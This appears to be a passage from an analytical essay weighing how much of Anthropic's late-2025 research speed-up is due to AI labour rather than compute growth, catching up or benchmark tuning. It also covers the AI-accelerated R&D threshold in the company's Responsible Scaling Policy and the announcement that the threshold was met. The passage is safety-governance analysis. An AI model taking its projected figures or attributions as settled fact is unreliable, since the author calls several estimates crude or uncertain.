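Another way to defend METR's 80% is to suppose that Anthropic hadn't had time to adjust. For AI labour to get 80% of the joint gain at a constant price, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the best adjustment by a year after the acceleration began. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because frontier laboratories constantly reconsider how to divide their compute. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, other projects took over most of the freed chips within a week. This supports his view, although moving chips is much quicker than obtaining new ones.

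The best test would be Anthropic's actual R&D compute use, but its spending allows a rough check. The company's compute bill grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate it would have reached $7 billion to $8 billion in the three months to September 2026. The actual bill was almost $10 billion, perhaps 30% above the trend. R&D took about 60% of the bill in 2025. R&D compute at 2.5 times its old trend would have cost more than the entire bill, and even 1.8 times the trend would have taken over 80% of it.

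R&D compute could reach 1.5 times its trend if R&D took about 70% of the bill. By Greenblatt's formula, that much extra compute explains about 20% of a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms, or about 30% if compute has two thirds of the weight, as OpenAI's spending suggests. The 2025 figures are projections and dollars are an imperfect measure of chips, but these estimates are evidence against an even split of the credit. R&D compute probably deserves some of it, as Tadepalli argues, but probably not enough to bring AI's share below half.

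Both sides of this argument measure compute against a trend that was already rising steeply, so they leave out the larger contribution of the trend itself. Kwa (2026) notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If all growth in compute had stopped in October 2025 but the labour uplift had still reached 5.3, algorithms a year later would be improving about 1.5 times as fast as before the acceleration, instead of 2.5 times. Training runs would also have stopped growing, so overall progress would be back at roughly its old pace.

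This estimate is crude and a little too pessimistic, because slower progress would also have used up fewer easy ideas. Still, if the formula is about right, the AI help behind a doubling at a company with fast-growing compute would only have offset the lack of new chips at a company that couldn't add any. AI labour would have contributed substantially there without accelerating progress.

Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute. As the first row of the table shows, if R&D compute were held to its old trend, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. If the increase in compute was the smaller one that Anthropic's spending suggests, such a rule would slow progress only from 2 times to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. A cap that stopped compute growth altogether would slow it much more.

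### Other explanations

Larger training runs are the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute and was confident that its growth hadn't sped up. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations supports this. The same evidence weakens the idea that old algorithms became more valuable as runs got bigger, since that effect could have caused an acceleration only if the runs had grown faster than before.

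Catching up may explain some of the rise. Followers can improve faster than leaders, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. But according to Kaplan, some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier, which catching up can't explain.

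Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A company can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests, and the models may then improve less on other work. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025, almost exactly when its index sped up. That spending would have brought some real improvement in coding and office work, but it would have raised scores on well-specified tasks the most. The people who built the environments would also deserve part of the credit that METR gives to AI. METR had access to data on reinforcement learning and may have taken this into account, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

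The pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, which is a reason for caution about attributing the measured speed-up to any single cause. The 2024 increase came with reasoning models, which people had developed well before AI wrote most of the laboratories' code. It can't directly explain METR's ratio, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and so already includes most of the faster period. But it shows that the pace can nearly double without much AI labour, and another such discovery in 2025 would look much the same on a benchmark index as a speed-up from AI labour.

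METR's and Anthropic's accounts of late 2025 allow for the possibility that AI sustained a speed-up that other factors had started. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. The 80% figure is therefore a claim about what sustains the pace now. Testing it would require knowing how quickly the gains from earlier discoveries would have run out without AI, and the published data provide little evidence about that.

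### Anthropic's own threshold

The answer matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. There are two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The second is for the pace of progress in capabilities to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace.

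The policy adds conditions to the doubling. Anthropic must compare the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison is stricter than METR's, which used a 19-month average that included the slow stretch. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for "a substantial part" of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Either Tadepalli's 44% or METR's 80% could count as a substantial part.

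In August, Anthropic judged that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the risk report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public wording understated this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

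Anthropic's public position shifted in about two weeks. In its first securities filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had already happened. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who compared the versions, points out that the company cited its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

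The policy allows this, since the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. The rule makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the work that caused it is over. But the announcement adds little evidence about the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and METR's report omits the forecasts at Anthropic's request.

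How soon a laboratory reaches the threshold depends on whether growth in compute counts towards it. In July, Kwa assumed that only the speed-up from AI counts, and considered a case in which compute grows eightfold in two years while the labour uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, the labour uplift doubles the pace of research and the extra compute multiplies it by about 2.5, for a total of about 5.1. On Kwa's assumption, a laboratory could therefore be doing research five times as fast as before when it first reached the threshold. But the policy tests whether overall progress has doubled and AI has plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so the same laboratory could reach the threshold sooner.
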